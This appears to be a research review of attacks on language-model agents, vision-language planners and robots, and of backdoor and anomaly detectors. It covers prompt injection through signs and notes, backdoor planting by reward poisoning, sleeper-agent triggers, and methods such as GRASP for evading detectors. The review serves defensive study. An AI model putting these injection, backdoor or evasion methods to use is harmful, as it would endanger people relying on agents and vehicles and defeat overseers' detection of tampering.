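Later Claude models did much better on attacks from the 2025 competition. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, Anthropic's web page of results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and close to zero even after 100 attempts. Most models in 2025 had failed on nearly every behaviour within 100 attempts. However, a model that resists old attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1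 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. That finding comes from a separate behavioural audit, but it is relevant here because many injections rely on false authority.

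TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had low failure rates against direct attacks through chat and higher ones against indirect attacks through tools and outside content. Indirect attacks also succeeded more often in the 2025 competition, at an average rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

For its next major model, OpenAI expanded its use of adversarial training in which the model learns from attacks produced by an automated attacker, GPT-Red. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. If queries were independent, an attacker would need about 330 for an even chance of success, up from 18.

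GPT-Red also supplied the attacks for this test, and KataGo, too, learned to beat the attackers it trained against, so the result is limited evidence that the training generalises. OpenAI's jailbreak tests are better evidence because they included attackers whose attacks were not in the training data. Some of these attackers adapted over several turns, and OpenAI reports that Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. The same may not be true of indirect injection, where the attacker usually can't hold a conversation with the model.

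### Which lessons from Go still hold?

Like KataGo, language models can be highly capable and still fall for simple tricks, such as instructions that a careful assistant would ignore. Many of these mistakes would also violate human robustness, the standard Tseng and colleagues proposed, because an ordinary person in the agent's place would not act on a stranger's request just because it appeared in a product review.

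Tests with old attacks are as misleading for language models, including some 2026 models, as they were for KataGo. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, made about 50,000 attempts on each of two Claude models with fixed jailbreak templates, and at most 0.2% succeeded. Almost all the successful jailbreaks came from attackers that rewrote their prompts after a refusal, usually within one or two revisions.

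There is weaker evidence that adapting an attack will always take little effort. Against the models and defences of 2025, it took far less effort than in Go. The search attack typically needed between 13 and 110 queries in the scenarios where it succeeded, while retraining an attacker against KataGo took more than a thousand GPU-days. OpenAI's figures suggest that the number of queries needed has since risen considerably, and they are the main reason to doubt that adversarial training must fail for language models as it did for KataGo. But OpenAI gives an average over queries for indirect injection, whereas the closest equivalent of the Go test would be to train a new attacker against the finished model, with plenty of computation, and see whether it eventually gets through.

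A low attack success rate is also less reassuring for a widely used agent than for a Go program. At 0.21%, an attacker who placed 10,000 injections where such agents would read them could expect about 21 to work. The attacker doesn't need to reach any particular victim and usually loses almost nothing when an attempt fails.

Developers of language-model agents can limit what an attacker is able to influence, an option that developers of Go programs lack. A "plan-then-execute" agent decides which tools to use before it reads any outside material, so an injection can't add a new step. Nasr and colleagues left these agents out of their tests because the attacks would be certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. An attacker might still affect the details of a planned step, such as which hotel the agent books. The method also suits only tasks whose steps are known in advance. An assistant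 that has to follow the instructions in an email, for example, can't plan every step before reading it.

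## What changes when a language model controls a vehicle or drone?

A prompt injection in an email can make a software agent send the wrong message. If a language model controls a vehicle, an attacker can write an instruction on a sign, and the result may be a collision. Vehicles and drones also depend on cameras and motors, so the older findings about altered images and sensor noise may apply to them.

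### Planners and direct control

In one design, a *vision-language model*, a language model that also accepts images, acts as a planner. It receives a camera image $I$ and a written task $p$, and writes a short command $y$, such as "land on the left roof". A conventional controller $c$ turns the command and the machine's measured state $x_t$ into motor signals $u_t$:

$$y = f(p, I), \qquad u_t = c(y, x_t).$$

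The controller's job is to carry out the command, so it may fly a drone smoothly to the wrong roof.

A vision-language-action model outputs movements directly instead of written commands, much as a MuJoCo agent outputs torques. In LIBERO, a popular simulator of robot-arm tasks, each action is seven numbers that control the movement, rotation and grip of the robot's hand (*Encoded but Not in Control*, 2026).

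### Signs that work as commands

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tests whether readable signs can mislead planners. In its three main tasks, a drone chooses a roof for an emergency landing, a car chooses its next action, and a drone looks for a particular police car. The attacker puts up a sign that favours the wrong answer. An automated search tries different words and colours on the model to find a sign that works across many images. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights but knows the developer's instructions to it.

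The headline success rates are 72.8% for landing, 81.8% for driving and 95.5% for tracking, but the detailed tracking results are 92.0% and 92.5%. The drone images came from simulators, and the driving images were real street photographs with the sign added digitally. The models were GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model.

The first three rows of the table show how often each model gave the attacker's answer on images not used in the search. The last two rows come from tests of a small physical car, in which another car blocked its way and printed signs had text encouraging it to go ahead.

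| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Physical car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Physical car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so the sign added only 18 percentage points in the driving task. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it is better at reading text. On the physical car, GPT-4o wrote that the car might collide with something, then gave the command to proceed because of the sign.

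The physical rates measure the model's commands in response to photographs from the car's camera, under varied lighting and positions, not how often the car would crash. The best evidence that an attack can succeed at the system level is a closed-loop flight simulation. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the safer roof, but a sign diverted it to a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs. Unlike the simulated car in the stop-sign tests, the drone apparently had no later stage that could make up for the mistake.

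Black-and-white signs often failed. In one example, GPT-4o did not follow a sign telling the car to proceed, but did when the same word appeared in different colours. In the landing task, well-chosen words in black and white worked on GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% when the search also chose the colours. In the tracking task, the figures were 86.5% and 92.0%. Poorly chosen words rarely worked in either task, whatever their colour.

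### Noticing a note and complying with it

Burbano and colleagues compared their signs with no sign, so their tests can't separate the effect of the message from that of an unfamiliar object. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a real robot's workspace with printed notes and asked three models to plan how to sort fruit. A neutral note that wished the reader a nice day never produced the outcome the attacker wanted. The 20 other notes produced it 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

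They split each success rate into two parts:

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{mentions note}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{mentions note}).$$

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of cases and complied in 76.7% of those. Gemini mentioned it in 52.1% and complied in 56.4% of those, while Qwen mentioned it in 24.2% and complied in 20.7% of those. Gemini therefore mentioned the note more often than GPT-4o but complied less often when it did. A developer who wants to reduce the risk needs to know which of the two rates is high.

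Notes written to look authoritative, such as fake safety notices, worked 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, while generic labels never worked. Giving the robot more detailed instructions did not always protect it, because notes that redefined the sorting rule succeeded only when the operator's command had stated one.

These rates may be too high for planners built on the models of late 2026, since newer models resist injected text much better in software tests. The samples are also effectively smaller than the number of trials suggests, because the study tested each model on 180 combinations of note, command and scene, and repeated each one ten times at a setting that makes answers nearly identical.

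A false sign can also mislead a robot that no longer sees it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers with the name of the wanted object around a simulated home. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes, which they had selected from 1,199 so that they could attribute failures to the stickers. The robot stored the false label in its map and often picked up and delivered the wrong object after the sticker was out of view. Cars that memorise road signs have a similar weakness.

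### Why a planner can't ignore all text

The simplest defence is to hide text from the model. When Samarakoon and colleagues masked all the text in their images, none of the attacks worked. However, a robot that can't read may be unable to find a warehouse shelf or choose the right medicine, and a car has to obey road signs.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this problem *trust-boundary confusion*, meaning that the model cannot reliably tell which text in a scene should override its instructions. They illustrate it with two edited street photographs. In one, the unprotected model was instructed to drive forward and did so despite a "Road Closed" sign ahead. In the other, an advertisement contained the words "turn right", and the model turned.

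These are single examples. The larger tests covered image editing and household robot tasks, with helpful or misleading text added to the images. In image editing, a filter that removed all embedded instructions reduced the rate at which a GPT-4o agent followed misleading text from 7.8% to 0%, and helpful text from 55.9% to 0%.

Chang and colleagues' own defence calls the model three times. In the first call, the model lists all the text and symbols in the image. In the second, it compares them with the user's instruction and judges whether they are a legitimate constraint. In the third, it writes a plan that follows or ignores them accordingly. The table shows how often seven models followed each kind of text, with and without the defence.

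| Model | Misleading text, before | Misleading text, after | Helpful text, before | Helpful text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
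| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

Without the defence, no attack on GPT-5 succeeded, but the model also ignored nearly all the helpful text, although it could read text in images well. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate at which the planner follows legitimate signs.

Across both kinds of task, the defence reduced the average rate for misleading text to 2.46%. It makes three calls instead of one, and the extra time matters in a moving car. Chang and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to fool both the reading and the judging steps, but they list adaptive attacks as an open problem. Such attacks defeated most of the text defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

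### Ordinary changes to what a robot senses

Vision-language-action models perform much worse on simulated tasks when conditions change. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 93,800 simulated episodes with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. The models succeeded 79% to 97% of the time without disturbances and 40% to 63% with them.

These averages depend on the choice of disturbances, so they don't predict success in a real kitchen or factory. The differences between disturbances are more informative. On average, covering part of the camera's view cut the models' success to 33% of normal, and delaying their actions cut it to 48%. Delay hurt all seven models to a similar degree, whereas motion blur cut one model's success to 2% of normal and another's to 69%. Normal performance was also a poor guide to robustness. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded 95%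 of the time without disturbances, but with them GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 57% of the time and AVA-VLA 50%.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and found that changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position lowered performance the most. The table shows success rates for three of the models.

| Model | Normal | New camera view | New starting position | New lighting | New wording |
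|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 61.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 81.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% | 73.2% |

A camera on the robot's wrist helped greatly when the main camera moved, presumably because the wrist camera's view of the hand and the object stayed much the same.

Small changes in lighting or camera angle can be harmless. In *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 59 of 80 simulated household episodes under normal conditions, 58 and 61 under two levels of changed lighting, and 59 with the camera slightly turned. Training can also help with larger changes. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) trains a model on several viewpoints and demonstrates it on a real robot with moving and hand-held cameras.

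OpenVLA-OFT's resistance to new wording is weak evidence of robustness, because the model seems to ignore much of its instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked models for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models often still went for the original object. The models had apparently learned which movement goes with which scene. A robot that ignores an input is unaffected by changes to it, like the simulated driving agent that scored the same under every attack. The text still has some influence, though. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adding a distracting instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.4% of its normal level.

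### Designed patterns and pixel changes

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, used full access to one robot policy to design square patterns 25 centimetres wide. They then placed the patterns under objects in simulated scenes and tested four other policies. Those policies succeeded 93% to 99% of the time without a pattern, 76% to 92% with a random one and 24% to 50% with a designed one. The random pattern also lowered success, so part of the damage comes from having any unfamiliar square in the scene. The designed patterns did much less harm when placed elsewhere on the table.

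Liu and colleagues report that printed copies also disrupted a real robot. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise reduced success on real robots, using a pattern designed from only the opening part of a run. Designed patterns can therefore mislead these models, as they can other learned controllers.

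Planners are also vulnerable to small pixel changes. Chang and colleagues, who had full access to Qwen2.5-VL, changed pixels by up to 16 grey levels and made an image-editing agent follow the attacker's goal 94% of the time, compared with 3% for random noise. Atari agents showed a similar gap between designed and random changes. But the attack worked at most 14% of the time on InternVL and 1% on GPT-4o, so an attacker without access to the planner's weights would probably do better with a legible sign. Ordinary image compression also stopped most of the pixel attacks, but a sign would normally remain legible after compression.

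Atari and MuJoCo agents can't be attacked through the meaning of words. Neither could the household robot's original object detector, because it can't read the stickers, so Iranmanesh and Liu had to add a model trained on images and text before they could test the attack. Defences for game agents also have an easier goal, because the agent should always act as if a perturbation to its observations weren't there. But a sign is a real part of the world, and the agent should sometimes obey it.

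### Commercial use

Vision-language-action models are already in use on public roads. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports that XPENG, a Chinese carmaker, began the full rollout of such a system on 22 September 2026. Some of its cars with older chips will receive a smaller version from December, and the rest in early 2027, according to *小鹏汽车：第二代VLA蒸馏版12月首批推送双Orin-X车型* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Phoenix's *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (2026) reports that XPENG has also tested the system in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and plans to start delivering it outside China in the first half of 2027.

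Carmakers' robots also haul battery cells, sort materials and greet customers, according to Gasgoo's *Are Automakers' "Competitors" About to Change?* (2026), though a robot can do these jobs without a language model.

XPENG's system assists a driver, who can take over. The company says that takeovers per 100 kilometres on small roads fell by 28% after it released the smaller version to some car models in September. That figure comes from ordinary driving, and none of the attack studies above tested XPENG's cars.

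## Do backdoor detectors that work on gridworld agents work on language models?

An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone deploys it. People who download a free model, or pay a company to train one, usually can't check how it was trained, and ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

From 2020, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme, which held contests to detect backdoored models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the contests in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. In each round, the organisers trained a set of models, some clean and some with a backdoor, and kept the test models on a sealed server. Teams submitted detectors that estimated the probability that each model contained a backdoor. A detector's ROC-AUC measures how well it ranked backdoored models above clean ones.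 The contests covered both gridworld agents and language models, so they allow a fairly direct comparison.

### Planting a backdoor by changing the reward

In *LavaWorld*, an agent has to cross a line of deadly lava through a single safe square and reach a green goal. It sees only the 7 by 7 squares in front of it. If an episode may last at most $T$ steps, the ordinary reward at step $t$ is

$$R(s_t)=\begin{cases}1-0.9\,\dfrac{t}{T}, & s_t=\text{goal}\\[4pt] 0, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

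With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that arrives at step 20 earns 0.82, and one that enters the lava earns nothing. To plant a backdoor, the organisers showed the agent a trigger in some of its training episodes and moved the reward from the goal to the lava:

$$\bar R(s_t)=\begin{cases}1-0.9\,\dfrac{t}{T}, & s_t=\text{goal, no trigger}\\[4pt] 1-0.9\,\dfrac{t}{T}, & s_t=\text{lava, trigger present}\\[4pt] 0, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

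This version follows Reese and colleagues' description in words rather than their printed formula, which replaces $R$ with $1-R$ whenever the trigger is present and $R$ is positive. Taken literally, the formula would give no reward for entering lava, yet the trained agents did walk into lava when they saw the trigger. The right mix of clean and poisoned episodes depended on the task and the trigger.

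The *LavaWorld* trigger multiplies the numbers in the agent's observation by one constant and adds another, producing values that the game never generates. An attacker would need to alter the signal between the sensor and the network, as in most observation perturbations. *Randomized LavaWorld* has a more realistic trigger, a cross of five lava squares in a world where lava is scattered at random. The cross can occur by chance but rarely does. Once the agent sees it, the reward changes for the rest of the episode so that only the lava in the cross earns anything. An attacker could set off this backdoor by arranging the scene.

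Two later rounds also put the trigger in the environment. In *Colorful Memory*, an agent must remember an object and find its match at the end of a corridor, and a pattern of wall colours makes it choose the wrong one. In a modified version of *Safety Gymnasium*, which uses MuJoCo, a simulated wheeled robot drives towards an obstacle instead of its target when other moving objects flank or follow the robot. As with an adversarial policy, the attacker only needs to move in ordinary ways in a space shared with the victim.

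The organisers also tried to get agents to learn concealed misbehaviour without planting it. They were looking for what philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well while people can stop it and misbehaves once they can't. They built simple environments with a signal representing an observer and rewards that made such a turn worthwhile. No agent developed one through ordinary training, although the organisers could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning the training or having the agent imitate examples. The failure is weak evidence about more capable systems, because these agents may have been too simple to discover the strategy. It also means the contest results apply only to planted backdoors.

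### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

*Weight analysis* looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights without running the model. A team starts with models already labelled as clean or backdoored. For each layer of each model, it calculates statistics such as the largest weight, the average, the spread and the singular values. It then trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from these statistics and applies it to the suspect model.

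Comparing networks by their weights is complicated because reordering the neurons in a layer changes the order of the weights but not what the network does. Sorting the weights first removes this difference but also discards information about their position. Sorting raised one detector's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small image classifiers trained from random starting weights, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on a group of classifiers that probably shared the same starting weights.

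*Trigger inversion* tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. For an image classifier, the program picks a possible target label, adds a patch to clean images and uses gradients to adjust the patch until the classifier gives that label. It then repeats this for other labels. If a small patch works on many images, the model probably has a backdoor. Clean models can also have such weaknesses, for example if they have learned to associate cows with grass, so the program needs further checks to avoid false alarms.

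Because text changes only in whole tokens, some methods represent each unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. They adjust the weights using gradients and gradually force the mixture towards a single word.

One successful method for gridworld agents measured how much small changes to each part of a clean observation altered the agent's choice of action and its estimate of future reward. In one example, nothing in a backdoored agent's response to nearby lava discouraged it from going there, even without the trigger. A classifier trained on these measurements scored 0.99 in *LavaWorld* and 0.98 in *Randomized LavaWorld*, with no retuning for the second game.

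### How well did the detectors do?

| Round | Models | Detectors included | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Randomized LavaWorld*, August 2023 | 296 | 19 that passed a threshold | 0.989 (mean) |
| *Colorful Memory*, September 2024 | 48 | 17 that passed a threshold | 0.947 (mean) |
| *Safety Gymnasium*, October 2024 | 80 | 8 that passed a threshold | 0.950 (mean) |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | Best from each of four teams | 1.00 |
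| Language models, October 2024 | – | All submitted | below 0.6 |

The means for the ag
 detectors overstate typical performance because, by default, Reese and colleagues included a detector only if its ROC-AUC reached 0.85, its probabilities were reasonably accurate and it could analyse more than half of the models. A mean over such detectors can't fall below 0.85, however many others failed. The October 2024 language-model figure has no such filter, but the filter can't explain the gap, because even the best language-model detector in that round scored below 0.6, while the best agent detectors scored close to 1.00. The language-model detectors' probabilities were also less accurate, by the contest's measure, than answering 50% for every model would have been.

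Small numbers of models make the scores less certain. If half of the 48 *Colorful Memory* models had backdoors, a single detector's score of 0.947 could be off by about 0.07 in either direction. The agents were also much smaller than the language models. Some *Colorful Memory* agents estimated future reward with layers of only 32 units, and a connection between two such layers has 1,024 weights. The language models in the April 2024 round had about 7 billion weights in total.

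Four detectors perfectly separated six backdoored models from six clean ones. A random ranking would do this only once in 924 tries, so the detectors had clearly picked up a real difference between the two groups. But the organisers had admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they ran the same four detectors on a set that included weaker backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing.

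### Which agents were hardest to classify?

Reese and colleagues also examined which properties of an agent were associated with wrong verdicts. Their statistical model for *Randomized LavaWorld* was too inaccurate to support conclusions. The table shows results from the other two agent rounds.

| Round | Property of the agent | Correct verdicts without it | Correct verdicts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
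| *Colorful Memory* | High reward in clean episodes | 94.9% | 85.4% |
| *Colorful Memory* | Backdoor works every time | 89.5% | 84.6% |
| *Colorful Memory* | Two 32-unit layers in the reward estimator | 92.4% | 81.6% |
| *Safety Gymnasium* | Second moving object in certain positions | 95.1% | 82.0% |
| *Safety Gymnasium* | Very high success rate in one test environment | 93.9% | 84.5% |
| *Safety Gymnasium* | Deeper network | 94.7% | 84.4% |
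| *Safety Gymnasium* | Narrower network | 93.8% | 85.3% |

The details of the trigger may matter too. Only 5 of 17 detectors correctly classified the one *Colorful Memory* agent whose trigger was a particular pattern of wall colours, though with a single agent, the pattern itself may not be the cause. The differences in the table are less certain than the number of verdicts suggests, because many verdicts concern the same few dozen agents.

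Detectors tended to do worse on agents that performed their normal task well. This is a problem for defenders, since an attacker who wants people to use a backdoored agent will also want it to perform well.

### Why did the language-model detectors fail?

Reese and colleagues give model size as one reason. A large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, whereas a small one needs fewer, larger changes that stand out. In one experiment with a fixed dataset and type of trigger, weight analysis became less accurate as the models grew. However, larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled examples. In *Safety Gymnasium*, deeper networks were harder to classify but wider ones were easier, so size alone was a poor predictor of difficulty even among small agents.

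Another reason is the number of possible triggers. Llama 2, the model behind the April round, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{45}$ ten-token phrases. Short fixed phrases are not necessarily harder to search for than lava patterns, since a 7 by 7 view in which each square either has lava or doesn't allows $2^{49}$ patterns, more than the number of three-token phrases. Triggers that aren't fixed phrases are a more serious problem. An attacker can use a topic, such as computer science, or ordinary context. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that turns harmful when the system prompt shows a certain year, and so passes standard safety tests.

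Detectors also had fewer models to learn from, because language models cost far more to train than gridworld agents. Some later rounds gave teams only one clean and one backdoored model. For image classifiers, one detector's accuracy rose by about 10% for each tenfold increase in the number of models it was trained on. A single clean *reference model* can also help, because a team can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and examine what changed. The organisers made all their language-model backdoors by fine-tuning existing models, which they say makes weight analysis much easier. A lack of reference models therefore better explains likely failures on models of unknown origin than it explains the failure in October 2024.

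None of these reasons fully explains why scores fell from 1.00 to below 0.6 between two language-model rounds. The backdoor's effect on the model's output probably matters more. In the April round, a fixed phrase produced a fixed response, and the models had memorised both. Given the word "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two words. The organisers then developed a subtler kind of backdoor, in which the model answers the question correctly and then adds an advertisement for an invented product, worded differently each time. The October round apparently used this kind.

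BAIT, a detector from the programme, shows how much a fixed response helps detection. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of the attacker's response, after a variety of ordinary prompts, and flags the model if it continues with the same text after almost any prompt. For Llama 2, this means 32,000 starting points, whereas searching for the trigger would mean $10^{45}$ possibilities. BAIT scored an average of 0.98 on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for five adapted inversion methods, although its developers had trained most of the test models themselves. It has no fixed text to find if the attacker's response is an advertisement that changes with every question.

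### Moving a method to a new domain

Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works in one domain often fails in another, and that teams had to do substantial work to adapt even the same general approach. One weight-analysis method scored 0.99 in *LavaWorld* and 0.95 in *Randomized LavaWorld* but 0.75 on models that detect objects in images. Existing trigger-inversion scanners took an average of 50 hours per object detector when the contest allowed 10 minutes, because each image contains many boxes that an attacker might target. A redesigned scanner took a few hundred seconds.

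Detectors in new domains therefore used the same general idea, reconstructing an attacker's trigger or response, but implemented it with different programs. A buyer can't use a detector's score on gridworld agents to predict how well even a closely related method will work on a language model.

### Newer evidence on language models

BAIT's results show that Reese and colleagues are too pessimistic about backdoors with fixed responses when they conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, that found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, without knowing the trigger or the response in advance. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, the true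 false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

All of those backdoors had fixed outputs. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code produce varied text, and for these the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models tested. Varied outputs therefore seem to make detection harder. The scanner also examines only the model, so it would miss an attack hidden in an agent's stored memory or in the program that connects the model to its tools.

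Other methods use a model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. Reese and colleagues trained probes to detect when a backdoor was active, using models made for the April 2024 round. The median ROC-AUC was 0.993. ROC-AUC averaged 0.998 when the attacker's response had always directly followed the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. These figures are from the best layer for each backdoor, so they are somewhat optimistic.

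More importantly, the probes learned from examples that contained the trigger, which a buyer wouldn't have. They also detect whether a particular input has set off a backdoor, whereas the contest detectors judge whether a model contains one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes trained without the trigger, on general pairs of contrasting statements. They scored above 0.99 at recognising when *sleeper agents*, models trained to behave well until a trigger appears, were about to misbehave. These probes work only while the model is running. The same is true of the monitor in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), which checks a model's answers and has been tried on one backdoored model.

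A buyer may not need the exact trigger to become suspicious. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a sleeper agent that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with a special marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious, although none of them set off the backdoor. Another model's trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method flagged role-play as an archaic character. A person could then investigate these themes. Attempts to find a backdoor's internal features without such guidance have been less successful. Reese and colleagues broke down the activations of one clean and one backdoored model into thousands of simpler features but could not identify any that belonged to the backdoor.

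The methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Access to the suspect model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Weights | Labelled clean and backdoored models |
| Gradient-based trigger inversion | Weights | Usually some clean inputs |
| BAIT | Prompts and the probabilities of next tokens | Ordinary prompts; a fixed response |
| Microsoft's scanner | Ability to run the model, without retraining | No knowledge of the trigger or response |
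| Reese and colleagues' probes | Activations | Examples containing the trigger |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Activations and the ability to fine-tune | No knowledge of the trigger |

Someone who uses a language model only through a company's website can't use any of these detectors. BAIT needs the least access. The BAIT paper also reports tests on three closed OpenAI models that were given backdoors for the study through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

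Attackers can also design backdoors to avoid detection. One TrojAI team developed GRASP, which plants a backdoor and changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, so that gradients no longer lead a search towards the trigger. GRASP defeated gradient-based inversion while the backdoor kept working. Attackers can also evade weight analysis by adjusting the weights to look normal. If a detector is public, an attacker can run it on a backdoored model and keep adjusting the model until it passes.

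## Do run-time detectors of manipulated or unfamiliar inputs keep working?

A run-time detector monitors a model's inputs and behavior while the model is running. Unlike a backdoor scanner, which examines a model before anyone uses it, the detector can catch problems that arise only in use, such as a manipulated camera image or a motor that has lost power. However, it has to work quickly, and an alarm helps only if the machine has a safe response, such as parking at the side of the road.

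### Visual foresight in Atari

In many Atari games, the recent frames and the agent's actions largely determine what the next frame will look like. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, used this to detect altered frames. For each game, they trained a network on a million frames of play to predict the current frame $\hat x_t$ from earlier frames and actions. The detector runs the policy $\pi$ on both the predicted frame and the observed frame $x_t$. It raises an alarm when the two sets of action probabilities differ by more than a threshold $H$:

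$$\lVert \pi(\hat x_t) - \pi(x_t)\rVert_1 > H .$$

Comparing actions works better than comparing pixels would, because these attacks changed each pixel by less than one grey level but still changed the agent's action. After an alarm, the agent can act on the predicted frame instead of the observed one.

In five games, visual foresight detected FGSM and two other attacks better than three single-frame detectors designed for image classification. It kept working through 200 attacked frames in a row, and agents that acted on its predicted frames still scored well when many frames were attacked.

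The attacker in these tests did not know about the detector. Lin and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would also have to fool the prediction network, which would be difficult, but they did not test this. The detector also depends on accurate predictions. In *Pong*, it improved as the prediction network's error fell. Lin and colleagues therefore expect the method to suit games and controlled indoor robots better than open environments, where the next image is much harder to predict.

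### Predicting positions and velocities

MuJoCo agents observe a few positions and velocities, which are easier to predict than images. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, turned common reinforcement learning environments into tests for detecting changed dynamics and built RIQN, a detector that raises an alarm when its predictions start to become inaccurate. A later detector, PEDM, uses several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and uses the prediction error as an anomaly score.

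Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, found that PEDM's performance depends heavily on the kind of change. In *CartPole*, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, PEDM's ROC-AUC was 0.90 to 1.00 for severe changes to forces, masses or actions, but 0.59 to 0.82 for minor ones.

They then tried a subtler change, in which the observations were noisy throughout each run, but the errors went from independent to correlated over time at a random moment. A smudge on a camera lens similarly causes the same error again and again. PEDM's average ROC-AUC was 0.59, not much better than guessing, because it checks one step at a time and each step still looked normal.

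Nasvytis and colleagues built another detector, DEXTER, which calculates statistics over the last ten steps. It scored highest in 17 of 18 tests of this kind, but it scored only 0.55 to 0.71 on the severe changes in *CartPole*. They suggest using both detectors together.

A good ROC-AUC doesn't guarantee a timely alarm. To decide when to raise one, they used a *cumulative sum*, which adds up how far each suspicion score $A_t$ exceeds its normal average $\bar A$:

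$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A\big).$$

The alarm goes off when $S_t$ passes a threshold. In *Reacher*, a simulated arm, PEDM scored 0.95 after a severe change to the strength of the actions. But the alarm took 197 steps on average in episodes of about 200, so in most runs it came near the end or not at all.

Simple detectors may be enough for the standard tests. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat more complicated detectors using two simple statistics and about one six-hundredth of the computation. This is encouraging for small drones with little computing power, but it also suggests that the anomalies in these tests are easy to detect.

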